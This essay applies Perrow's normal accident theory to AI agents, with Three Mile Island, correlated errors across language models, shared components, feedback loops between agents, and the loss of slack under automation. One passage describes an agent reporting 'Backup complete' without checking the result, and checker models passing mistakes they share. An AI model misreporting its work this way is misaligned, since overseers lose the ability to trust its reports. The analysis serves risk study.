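# Tight coupling and interactive complexity in systems that embed AI

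## Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies remain open to serious accidents however carefully people run them. Charles Perrow, an organizational sociologist at Yale, set it out at length in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the system's parts can affect one another along paths that are unplanned, unfamiliar or not visible. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, with little slack and few alternative ways to proceed. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and will spread before anybody understands them. He came to this view by studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

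### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partially melted down on March 28, 1979. Water in the plant's primary loop ran through the reactor core under high pressure and carried heat to the steam generators. There the heat turned water in a secondary loop to steam, which drove the turbine. At about 4 a.m., according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a mechanical or electrical failure stopped the main pumps feeding the secondary loop. The turbine shut down automatically, and then the reactor did. This ended the chain reaction, but radioactive products in the fuel give off heat for days after a shutdown, so the core still needed cooling.

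Emergency feedwater pumps started, as they should have, but pumped against valves that maintenance workers had left shut two days earlier. A repair tag hung over one of the two indicator lights that might have shown the valves were closed, and the operators took eight minutes to discover the problem, as Dick Piccard recounts in his *Book Review* of Perrow (2011), written for a course at Ohio University. Meanwhile the primary loop could not shed its heat, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that regulates the loop's pressure. It should have closed once the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open.

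The control panel's light for this valve showed only that a signal to close had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, roughly a third of the total, escaped through the opening over 140 minutes.

No instrument measured the water level over the core. Water always filled the reactor vessel to the top in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressurizer, and assumed that if it was high enough, water covered the core. But as the pressure dropped, water in the core was turning to steam, and the steam bubbles took up room, so the pressurizer could read high while the vessel was losing water.

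Emergency pumps were by then forcing cold water into the primary loop, and the pressurizer looked likely to fill completely. The operators had been trained to prevent this, because the cushion of steam in the tank absorbs shock waves that might otherwise break pipes. They therefore cut back the flow. Later the reactor coolant pumps began to vibrate in the low pressure, and the operators turned them off. The water level in the vessel fell and the core overheated.

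Over half of the core melted. Perrow (2001) wrote in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, that all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh some two hours into the accident. The containment building held. The NRC estimates that the roughly 2 million people living around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and the studies it cites found no detectable effects on health.

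The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, identified six potential human, design and mechanical failures, beginning with the closed valves. Perrow counted four: the loss of feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. By Piccard's account, all four were in place within the first thirteen seconds. The count depends on how finely one divides the events, and the exact number matters little. Perrow put more weight on the fact that three of his four failures had happened before without disaster, and that the operators would have easily handled any one of them alone. If the light had been accurate, the crew would have known that the relief valve was stuck open and leaking, and if the valve had closed, the false light would have been a minor fault for the next maintenance shift to fix. Together, the stuck valve and the misleading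 light hid a loss of coolant from trained operators who were looking for trouble.

Critics blamed the operators for cutting back the emergency water. Perrow replied that the instruments had given them correct but misleading indications, and that they then made matters worse by doing what their training required. The plant's designers had not imagined that pockets of steam could make the indications misleading in this way. Perrow wrote a paper on the accident's organizational side for the President's Commission that investigated it, and developed the argument in *Normal accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), three years before the book.

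### Linear and complex interactions

Most interactions in any plant or organization follow a planned sequence, and Perrow calls these linear. For example, a pump feeds a tank, the tank feeds a boiler, and if the pump fails the boiler runs dry. He also counts an interaction outside the planned sequence as linear if anyone can see it. A crane operator whose cable is giving way above a boiler, for instance, knows what will happen next.

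Complex interactions are those that nobody intended, or that a designer intended but that occur so rarely that people have forgotten them. The people present either cannot see them or cannot make sense of them. Perrow's 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents* illustrates this with an oil tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck on the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts had the wreck in the wrong place and gave its depth for a season when the river ran higher. The wreck cut a gash just where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. When a trained fire crew later opened a door, a series of explosions drove them back, and they gave up on that part of the ship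 because they believed it was full of explosive gas. The explosions had actually come from three nearly empty gas tanks, stored inside the door until they could be exchanged for full ones, which had burst in the heat.

The cargo and the engine room were connected only because they were next to each other, not because anyone had designed them that way. Proximity is the first item on Perrow's list of what makes a system complex, followed by components that serve several subsystems at once. If a heat exchanger that cools one process and warms another breaks, it disturbs both, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. This is a common-mode failure, in which several parts fail at once because they share something. The list also includes feedback loops, controls that affect one another, poorly understood processes, and information that operators can get only indirectly, like the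 water level at Three Mile Island.

Designers often accept tight coupling and interactive complexity in exchange for efficiency. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another saves fuel but links two stages that could have been separate.

Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Perrow regards the manufacture of F-16 fighters as linear, though far from simple, and a university as complex. He also insists that the difference is one of degree, because linear interactions predominate in every system. Piccard estimates that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in systems prone to this kind of accident, compared with 99 percent in others, which means the accident-prone systems have ten times the share of complex interactions.

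### Loose and tight coupling

An unforeseen interaction may do little harm if people have time to work out what is happening, and whether they do depends on coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes such as chemical reactions continue whether or not anyone is ready to attend to them. The steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. Supplies, equipment and staff are matched closely to the need, which leaves little slack, meaning spare time, capacity, staff or choice to absorb a disturbance. PSNet's note on *Normal Accidents* (2019), written for people who work on patient safety, emphasizes time, because once such a process has started, someone must complete it within a certain period. The note describes many health care organizations as complex but, by this criterion, only hospitals as tightly coupled.

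People can usually rescue a loosely coupled system by improvising. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the class can meet next week, without any advance planning. Tight coupling removes most such chances, so whatever will stop a failure from spreading has to be in place beforehand. This includes spare parts, backup systems and buffers, such as stocks, queues, delays or barriers placed between two parts so that trouble in one does not immediately reach the other. Perrow accepts that some improvisation is possible even in a reactor. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant circulating with two pumps that were not designed for the purpose. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. He thinks such luck is uncommon. He also does not assume that loosely coupled systems are well protected, because their designers tend to count on improvisation and leave out quite obvious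 safety devices.

A system's coupling can change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled when new rules on the separation of aircraft and narrower routes became technically feasible. Perrow writes that most systems that began both complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

### The grid

Perrow charted the two dimensions on separate axes, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight.

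A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When part of it fails, engineers can understand what has happened but may be unable to stop the failure from bringing down the next part. Perrow classes an assembly line as linear and loosely coupled. A fault halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments, committees and students affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and a university even values some of these surprises, but it can find another dean or retract a mistaken decision. The nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, as are chemical plants, aircraft and space missions.

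These placements rest on Perrow's judgment and are open to dispute. Piccard uses the assembly line to illustrate *tight* coupling, because a line that doesn't respond promptly to a breakdown at any station will turn out a long run of defective goods. Later researchers have tried to replace judgment with measurement, with mixed success.

Coupling and complexity also bear on who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because events move fast, the correct response is fixed in advance, and only people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the operators nearest to a small, odd failure have much chance of understanding it, and they must be free to act on what they find. A dam can be run centrally and a university can be decentralized, but a nuclear plant needs both kinds of control, and Perrow doubted that any organization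 could have both at once. At Three Mile Island, the rule about the pressurizer was the sort of standing instruction that central control depends on, and it was wrong for a situation that its writers had not imagined. But operators who are free to improvise may take steps whose consequences no one has analyzed. Perrow found that risky organizations generally erred toward centralization, though he conceded that immediate, centralized responses had advantages, and he saw no clear way out short of massive redesign. Proponents of a rival account, high reliability theory, are more hopeful about what training and a commitment to safety at every level can achieve.

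### What "normal" means

Perrow divides accidents into two kinds. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated path. In a normal accident, which he also calls a system accident, several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not foresee. A component failure accident can also involve several failures, so the distinction depends on whether anyone had anticipated how one would lead to the next.

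Perrow called accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, not because they are common, as many readers assume. He compared this to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, restates the idea in engineering terms. Failure is one of the behaviors the system can produce, and it remains possible because the designers didn't foresee it. If they had, they would probably have removed it.

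Perrow's estimates, which Piccard reports, show that he considered system accidents rare. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow estimated that 90 percent described incidents, in which the trouble stayed within a single part or unit, such as a valve or a steam generator. The other 10 percent were accidents, which disrupted a subsystem or the entire plant, and perhaps 5 or 10 percent of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 a year, or at most 1 percent of reports, and hardly any did serious harm.

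In the 1999 edition, Perrow reviewed the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and concluded that none was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case, and all four accidents were avoidable. In the purest kind of system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong. Three Mile Island does not meet this standard, since by Perrow's own account the company's people did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He claimed that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had, but a single accident at a plant with lax habits cannot establish that.

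A normal accident need not be a catastrophe. After Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, the US government counted 17 releases in American plants over 20 years with the same potential for catastrophe. None of them occurred under the other conditions present at Bhopal, such as a large population nearby that had no warning. Still, Perrow wanted society to give up technologies whose worst case was bad enough and whose alternatives were cheap, and he included nuclear power and nuclear weapons among them.

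Perrow later narrowed the theory's scope. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the date change to 2000 would set off failures around the world. Many failures did occur, but they stayed isolated, so that a cash machine or a power plant could fail without causing others to fail. People had spent heavily on repairs beforehand and were watching closely, but Perrow still concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. His theory fits single, hard-wired systems such as a reactor or an airplane, and these may be only loosely coupled to one another.

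### When safety devices cause accidents

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to add more parts, such as a backup pump, an alarm or an automatic cutoff. Perrow objected that each addition can itself fail and can interact with everything already there. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that common-mode failures came from adding complexity to designs and complained that every proposed fix added more components and complexity.

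The best example of a safety device causing an accident is the Fermi breeder reactor near Monroe, Michigan. A safety committee had insisted on adding a zirconium sheet as a protective device. Builders did not secure it properly, and it did not appear on the blueprints. The liquid sodium coolant tore it loose and carried it to a spot where it blocked the flow, and part of the core overheated. The accident damaged four fuel subassemblies and welded two of them together. Perrow classed it as a component failure accident, but the component was there only because of the concern for safety. A simpler example is the check valve, which stops liquid from flowing backward between two tanks. It may pass liquid the right way for years, gathering dirt and rust, and then jam when the flow finally reverses. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system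 helped cause the meltdown.

Piccard, who is sympathetic to Perrow, thinks that redundant systems make nuclear plants safer, and that emergency core cooling probably brings a net gain even though Three Mile Island showed how it can fail. The examples therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that safety devices do more harm than good overall. They support the weaker claim that an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of a pump and its backup, as though the failures were independent, will underestimate the chance that both fail, partly because the backup itself adds complexity.

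### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions, such as running code, placing orders or changing server settings, with little or no human approval of each step. Perrow's theory is relevant to such agents because they work quickly without pausing for human review, people often cannot tell why they acted as they did, and they increasingly work on what other agents have produced. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists autonomy, opacity and speed among the sources of risk, and describes how one agent's outputs become another's inputs, creating chains of errors that human operators find hard to detect. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), some hazards are absent when each agent operates alone, so tests of single agents cannot predict them. The four failures at Three Mile Island were likewise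 hazardous only in combination. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns of "strong coupling" between agents, meaning that they are too similar as well as too close, so the term includes part of what Perrow would call common-mode failure. These works identify ways in which things could go wrong but do not show how often they do. But Perrow's reassurance about the year 2000 rested on the loose links between systems, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is about agents that companies deploy across the boundaries between organizations, where those links are.

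## How AI adds interactions that nobody designed

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, each a possible interaction. Ten parts make 45 pairs and a hundred parts make 4,950. The number of larger groups grows even faster. By Perrow's count, it took four failures together to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. There are 210 ways to pick four parts out of ten and about 3.9 million ways to pick four out of a hundred, which is too many for anyone to review in advance.

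Even so, the number of pairs alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. An assembly line with a hundred stations also has 4,950 pairs, but its designers planned only 99 links, each from one station to the next, and the other pairs hardly affect one another. The danger depends on how many paths the designers did not plan. Conventional software limits unplanned paths by restricting its input. A billing program may accept a date, an amount and an account number, each in a fixed format, and reject everything else. An AI agent usually runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The agent can read emails, documents, web pages and other agents' messages, and act on any of them with whatever tools it has. Any text it can read may therefore change what it does, and its designers cannot list those texts in advance.

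### Earlier applications of Perrow to AI

Several authors applied Perrow's theory to AI before agents of this kind were common. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many AI applications might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. These applications contain feedback loops that operators can only infer from overall behavior, and when an output is wrong, the cause may lie in a sensor, the training data or some other component. Opacity also makes it harder to learn from near-accidents, because operators may not know what one would look like. Maas allowed for exceptions, such as a court that uses an algorithm in sentencing but still acts at the speed of a human organization, which leaves time to spot errors. He argues from resemblances between AI and older technologies and gives no accident rates.

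Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the theory into a checklist. The user rates the coupling around an AI component and the complexity of its interactions, then looks up the risk of a system accident in a table. The risk is catastrophic if the coupling is tight and the interactions are complex, and medium if only one of these is true. However, users can only rate the interactions they think of. In one worked example, Williams and Yampolskiy rated a robot vacuum cleaner's movements as a medium risk, with damage of a few hundred dollars at most, but they added a footnote about a similar robot that had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

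In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's grid of complexity and coupling. They described the AI of the time as highly complex but not tightly coupled, because "few systems pipe models together." That put it in the same quadrant as universities. They expected future models to be both complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. Many language applications already consisted of several models in a row, and most inherited the errors of an underlying language model. Some developers used one model's output to train another. A conference panelist had suggested combining language models with self-driving cars, which would connect the models to the brakes and steering.

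Bianchi and colleagues use "coupling" to mean how much components depend on one another. Williams and Yampolskiy use it to mean how densely components are connected, though they assess time delay separately. Both uses are looser than Perrow's, who judged coupling by time and slack. If five models run in a chain overnight and a person reads the results in the morning, the system has many connections but is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense. The 2023 forecast therefore contains two predictions, that AI systems would become more connected and that they would leave less time to intervene.

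The prediction about connections has come true. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes systems in which models vote on answers, criticize one another's work and divide a task among many copies. How much time such systems leave to respond to a failure depends on how companies deploy them.

### Shared components

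Two firms that have never dealt with each other share a component if both use the same language model or rent computers from the same cloud provider. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, treats dependence on one provider as a source of simultaneous losses. It also gives two reasons for reassurance: providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers keep a backup ready with another provider. Such a backup is useful when a model stops responding, but less useful when the model gives a wrong answer, because the other provider's model may give the same one.

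*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second ranking, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, and 2.2 points higher when the two models came from the same company.

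Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing overstates how closely their failures are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, often because it looked plausible. Tieman and Markou corrected for this when they tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Shared failures still exceeded chance, but the excess was about half as large among the least similar pairs. They measured similarity by compressing the models' answers to unrelated prompts together to see how much text the answers had in common.

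Correlation limits what a user gains by consulting more models. Suppose N models make errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the variance in their trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. This variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 for any number of models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows the same limit in a simpler form. For 98.4 percent of the benchmark's questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

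Programs that AI writes also fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. This increase was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model had written all the programs, the figure was below 30 percent.

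People also make correlated mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defense program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so the specification was a shared component too. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed.

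In forecasting, AI models' errors seem to be more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters usually show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is rough because the paper takes that range from earlier studies. The correlation also varies with the task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems, and the correlations between pairs ran from about 0.38 to 0.65.

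Similar behavior does no harm when the models are right. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline, though the experiment partly measured whether the agents would follow instructions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical defense of letting many institutions use one algorithm, warns against arguing by analogy with a farmer who loses everything by planting a single crop. But it gives some weight to the objection that a single algorithm draws on less information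 than several different ones. This objection is the relevant one for accidents, because a second opinion can catch an error only if it can differ from the first.

### Proximity

AI agents that can reach the same files, memory or credentials can affect each other without a designed connection, as the neighboring oil tank and pump room did on the *Dauntless Colocotronis*. For example, one agent might tidy a company's shared folder and merge two price lists that look like duplicates, when another agent reads one of those lists every night to prepare orders. Each agent does its own job properly, but the orders go out with the wrong prices because of a link between the agents that no diagram of the system would show.

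Shared memory, meaning notes that agents keep from one task to the next, can carry a mistake into later tasks. An agent may write down a wrong assumption about a customer, and another may rely on it weeks later, after everyone has forgotten where it came from. If several agents share one account's credentials, one can use up the account's quota and stop the others. The log will show only the account's name, so an investigator cannot tell which agent did what.

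Bianchi and colleagues give a household example that involves no agents. Children used Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to order toys without their parents' knowledge. The speech recognition, the shop and the payment system all worked, but the problem came from combining them in a device that anyone in the room could speak to.

Unlike correlated errors, many of these paths are easy to remove, for example by giving each agent its own folder and account. But agents that work together need to share something, and each thing they share brings back some of the paths.

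### Feedback

When one agent's output becomes another's input, the effects can return to where they began. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes such loops in a smart-grid scenario and a welfare scenario. In the welfare scenario, a citizen's AI agent applies for a benefit, and the public agency's AI agent estimates the risk of fraud from data such as postal code and education, which can be proxies for ethnicity or poverty. The agency's agent labels the applicant "high risk" and passes the label to the agents of other authorities, such as the tax office and the employment service.

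Those agents receive the label without the data or model behind it, and treat it as a fact about the person, like an address. They also use similar data and scoring methods, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each agency's result appears to confirm the others'. The citizen's agent adapts by standardizing its answers or withholding data. The agencies' agents may treat this as suspicious and lower the citizen's standing further, which may cause the citizen's agent to adapt again.

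False confirmation can make fraud look much more likely than it is. Suppose 2 percent of applicants commit fraud, and a "high risk" label is four times as likely for a fraudulent applicant as for an honest one. One label then raises the probability of fraud from 2 percent to about 7.5 percent, and three independent labels would raise it to about 57 percent. If two of the three labels just repeat the first, the correct figure is still about 7.5 percent, but an official who sees three agencies agree has no way of knowing that the labels aren't independent.

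The scenario is a forecast. The study identifies no existing welfare system that uses interacting agents in this way, and its main precedent is SyRI, a simpler Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. SyRI did not officially process ethnicity, but people in neighborhoods it classed as high-risk were more likely to receive a negative profile. Agencies could share its risk reports with one another, and the people concerned did not learn of them.

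The scenario belongs with universities on Perrow's grid, where interactions are complex but coupling is loose. Benefit decisions often take weeks and officials can reverse them, which is the kind of exception Maas had in mind. However, this slack helps only if somebody notices the error, and here the official sees agreement while the citizen sees nothing. Harm would probably build up over months. A sudden cascade would need tighter coupling, which is more plausible in the study's smart grid, where trading agents react to one another's electricity purchases as they happen.

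### Indirect information

An agent's report that it has finished a task can mislead in the same way as the valve light at Three Mile Island. An agent may report "Backup complete" when it has only sent the command and seen no error message, and the backup file may be empty. Someone who supervises many agents cannot inspect every file and has to rely on summaries, which the agents or another model may have written.

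Bianchi and colleagues point out that older translation software worked in separate steps, with checks between them that could catch an error before it went further. A single neural network now does the whole job, which leaves nowhere to put those checks. Agents bring back some intermediate steps, because people can read the messages that pass between them, but a readable explanation may still be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy compare the problem to experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had separated. The left hemisphere confidently explained actions that the right had taken, without knowing the reasons for them.

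A common remedy is to have a second model check the first, but correlated errors weaken this check too. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Mistakes that both models make are therefore the most likely to pass the check, and the supervisor sees only that the work has passed.

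A checker from another developer may still share the errors of the model it checks. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the larger of two Qwen models made errors more like those of a Gemma model than those of the smaller Qwen model. Replacing the original judge raised accuracy by 10 percentage points when the new judge's verdicts were least similar to the original's, and by 3 points when they were most similar. The paper compared only six arrangements, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that buyers who want an independent check should compare the models' mistakes rather than rely on who developed them.

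### How agents can make a system simpler

Agents can also remove interactions. Ten office systems that exchange data in different formats may need up to 45 translators, one for each pair, and each translator can break when somebody changes a form. One agent that can read all ten formats needs only ten connections. It can also handle a misspelled name or a missing heading that would stop a conventional program.

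Agents may also help operators understand faults. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment with a simulated household robot in which a language model used the robot's internal state to explain a failure in one sentence. The explanations were right about 90 percent of the time, and inexperienced users became better at fixing the fault. They did best when the sentence gave a reason, such as that the robot could not reach an object because it was too far away. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such help, and two pressure gauges that contradicted each other added to their confusion. Explanations can confuse operators too, and Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading one can be worse than an alarm with no explanation. They consider the risk limited if the explanations are accurate enough, if there is a bound on how wrong they can be, or if the operator knows to doubt them.

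The agent that replaces 45 translators also makes all ten systems depend on one component. Its flexibility removes a safeguard as well. If an order gives the delivery date as "03/04/27" and the receiving program requires the month in words, the program rejects the order and somebody has to ask what the sender meant. An agent may interpret the date as March 4 when the sender meant April 3, and the order goes through. Designers can have a strict program check the agent's output for missing fields and impossible values, but it won't catch this error because March 4 is a valid date.

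## How automation removes time and slack

A misread delivery date does little harm if somebody spots it before the truck leaves. Automation affects whether anyone does, because it changes how fast the order moves and how much slack there is along the way.

### The recovery condition

An organization can recover from an error only if it responds before the error has spread beyond repair:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the damage is beyond repair.

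Any of the three terms on the left can be the longest. Noticing took longest at Three Mile Island, where coolant escaped for 140 minutes mainly because the operators did not know that the relief valve was open. In a company where only one manager is allowed to shut down the website, deciding may take longest if that manager is away.

Suppose the whole response takes 60 minutes. In that time, an error that doubles every hour will reach twice its original size, while one that doubles every 10 minutes will double six times and reach 64 times its original size. An error that doubles every d minutes grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) during a response of R minutes. This factor depends only on the ratio R/d, so if a process becomes six times faster, the response must also become six times faster to keep the damage the same.

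A large system gains little protection from its size when errors spread exponentially. If the number of affected records doubles every 10 minutes, an error that starts in one record reaches a thousand in about 100 minutes and a million in about 200. Staff therefore have only about 100 more minutes to respond in a database a thousand times larger.

Some errors do damage at a steady rate, as when an agent sends 100 wrong invoices an hour. Others leave no time to respond while they spread, as when a faulty setting goes to every machine at once. The time people have to respond also depends on whether they can undo the damage. A company can correct an invoice the next day, but it may never recover a payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money.

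Automation can speed up both an error's growth and the response to it. Suppose the 60-minute response consists of 30 minutes to notice the error, 25 to decide what to do and 5 to act. A monitoring program cuts the first part to one minute, so the response takes 31 minutes. If automation elsewhere in the company also makes the error double every 10 minutes instead of every hour, the error grows almost 9-fold during the response, compared with 2-fold before any automation. The monitoring is still worth having, since growth would be 64-fold without it. But to return to 2-fold growth, the company would have to respond within 10 minutes, and the decision alone takes 25. This puts pressure on the company to automate the decision as well.

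### Load and delay

Response time also depends on how busy people and machines already are. The simplest model of a queue has one server, which could be a technician, a computer or a payment desk. Jobs arrive at random and vary in length. If the load is the share of the time that the server is busy, the average number of jobs in the system, including the one in progress, is

load / (1 − load).

At 80 percent load there are 4 jobs in the system on average, and at 95 percent there are 19. The average time from a job's arrival to its completion is the length of a typical job divided by (1 − load). If a typical job is 10 minutes of work, that average is 50 minutes at 80 percent load and 200 minutes at 95 percent. At the higher load, the server completes about 19 percent more work, but jobs take four times as long on average.

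Spare capacity matters most in a surge. If 5 percent more jobs arrive than usual, the server at 80 percent load moves to 84 percent, and its average number of jobs rises from 4 to just over 5. The server at 95 percent moves to 99.75 percent, and its average eventually climbs to 399. With 6 percent more jobs, that server receives more work than it can do, and its queue grows without limit.

In real queues, jobs wait less than the formula predicts if they arrive at regular intervals, and longer if they arrive in batches. An organization can also let urgent repairs jump the queue. Even so, delay rises steeply near full load in almost any queue with irregular arrivals. Scheduling software that keeps staff and machines busier therefore saves money on ordinary days but slows the response when a fault causes a surge of complaints and repeated requests.

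### Five kinds of slack

Organizations keep slack in many forms, such as idle servers, spare time, stocks, substitutes and approval steps, and automation affects each differently.

A program that processes the day's orders in one nightly batch gives staff until evening to correct a mistake made in the morning. An agent that places each order as it arrives removes those hours. Automation can also save time. A monitoring program may detect a jump in error messages within seconds, and automatic rollback, which restores the previous version of a program when a new one malfunctions, can cut a repair from hours to minutes. But rollback reverses only what a computer can undo, so it can restore the old ordering program but can't recall goods that a supplier has already shipped.

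Stocks let work continue when supplies stop. Suppose a hospital pharmacy holds ten days' supply of a drug, and better forecasts allow it to manage with two. In most months nobody notices, and the hospital saves money on storage and expired drugs. Then the supplier's ordering system fails for three days and the pharmacy runs out. The hospital could have used the same forecasts to decide which drugs needed a larger reserve, but that would have saved less money. Data is an exception to this trend toward smaller stocks, because computers can make and store backup copies cheaply.

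Automation often reduces spare capacity among people and increases it among machines. A company that gives routine work to agents may employ fewer people who can deal with an unusual fault. But it can rent more servers for an hour, or start twenty more copies of an agent to clear a backlog. The extra agents don't help if the backlog consists of requests waiting for a person's approval, and they may make it longer. Rented capacity can also run short if many companies need it from the same provider on the same day.

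A substitute is another way to get the same result, such as a paper form, a second supplier or a clerk who remembers the old procedure. Companies tend to drop these after they automate, since an unused procedure costs money to maintain and staff forget how it works. A general-purpose agent can substitute for a failed program, because it can often read the documents the program was supposed to process. It is a weaker substitute for another agent built on the same language model, because both agents are likely to make the same mistakes.

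Approval steps delay work until somebody approves it, and AI agents remove most of these steps by design. Even an approver who signs everything unread provides some slack, because somebody else may notice a mistake while the request sits in the approver's inbox. Automated tests can replace part of this protection. A company can run thousands of them on every change, more consistently than a tired engineer would, but they check only for failures that somebody thought of.

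Automation can add slack as well as remove it, and managers partly choose which. But they always have a reason to remove it, because the savings appear in every month's accounts, while the benefits of slack appear only when something goes wrong.

### The patching rush of November 2026

In the fall of 2026, many organizations lost slack they had wanted to keep. A patch is an update that repairs a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. Patches sometimes break things because they change code that other programs depend on, so careful companies test them before installing them. AI made vulnerabilities much easier to find, for defenders and attackers alike, so companies had more patches to install and less time to test each one.

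In July, the European Union's risk board for the financial system, the ESRB (2026), had already warned of "the collapse of defensive time buffers" and of the need to patch urgently without causing operational failures. The Bank of England's financial stability report that month contained a similar warning, according to a summary by the banking trade body UK Finance (2026).

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counted 1,093 in the main monthly release on November 10. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, put the number at about 1,090 and asked whether the exact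 figure still mattered.

The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Qualys's figures imply a little over 60 fixes in November 2025, but Krebs gives an average of around 100 a month at that time, which would make the increase about elevenfold. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA reportedly blame US outages on patches* that there were about 1,400 fixes in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier, a roughly eightfold increase. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws.

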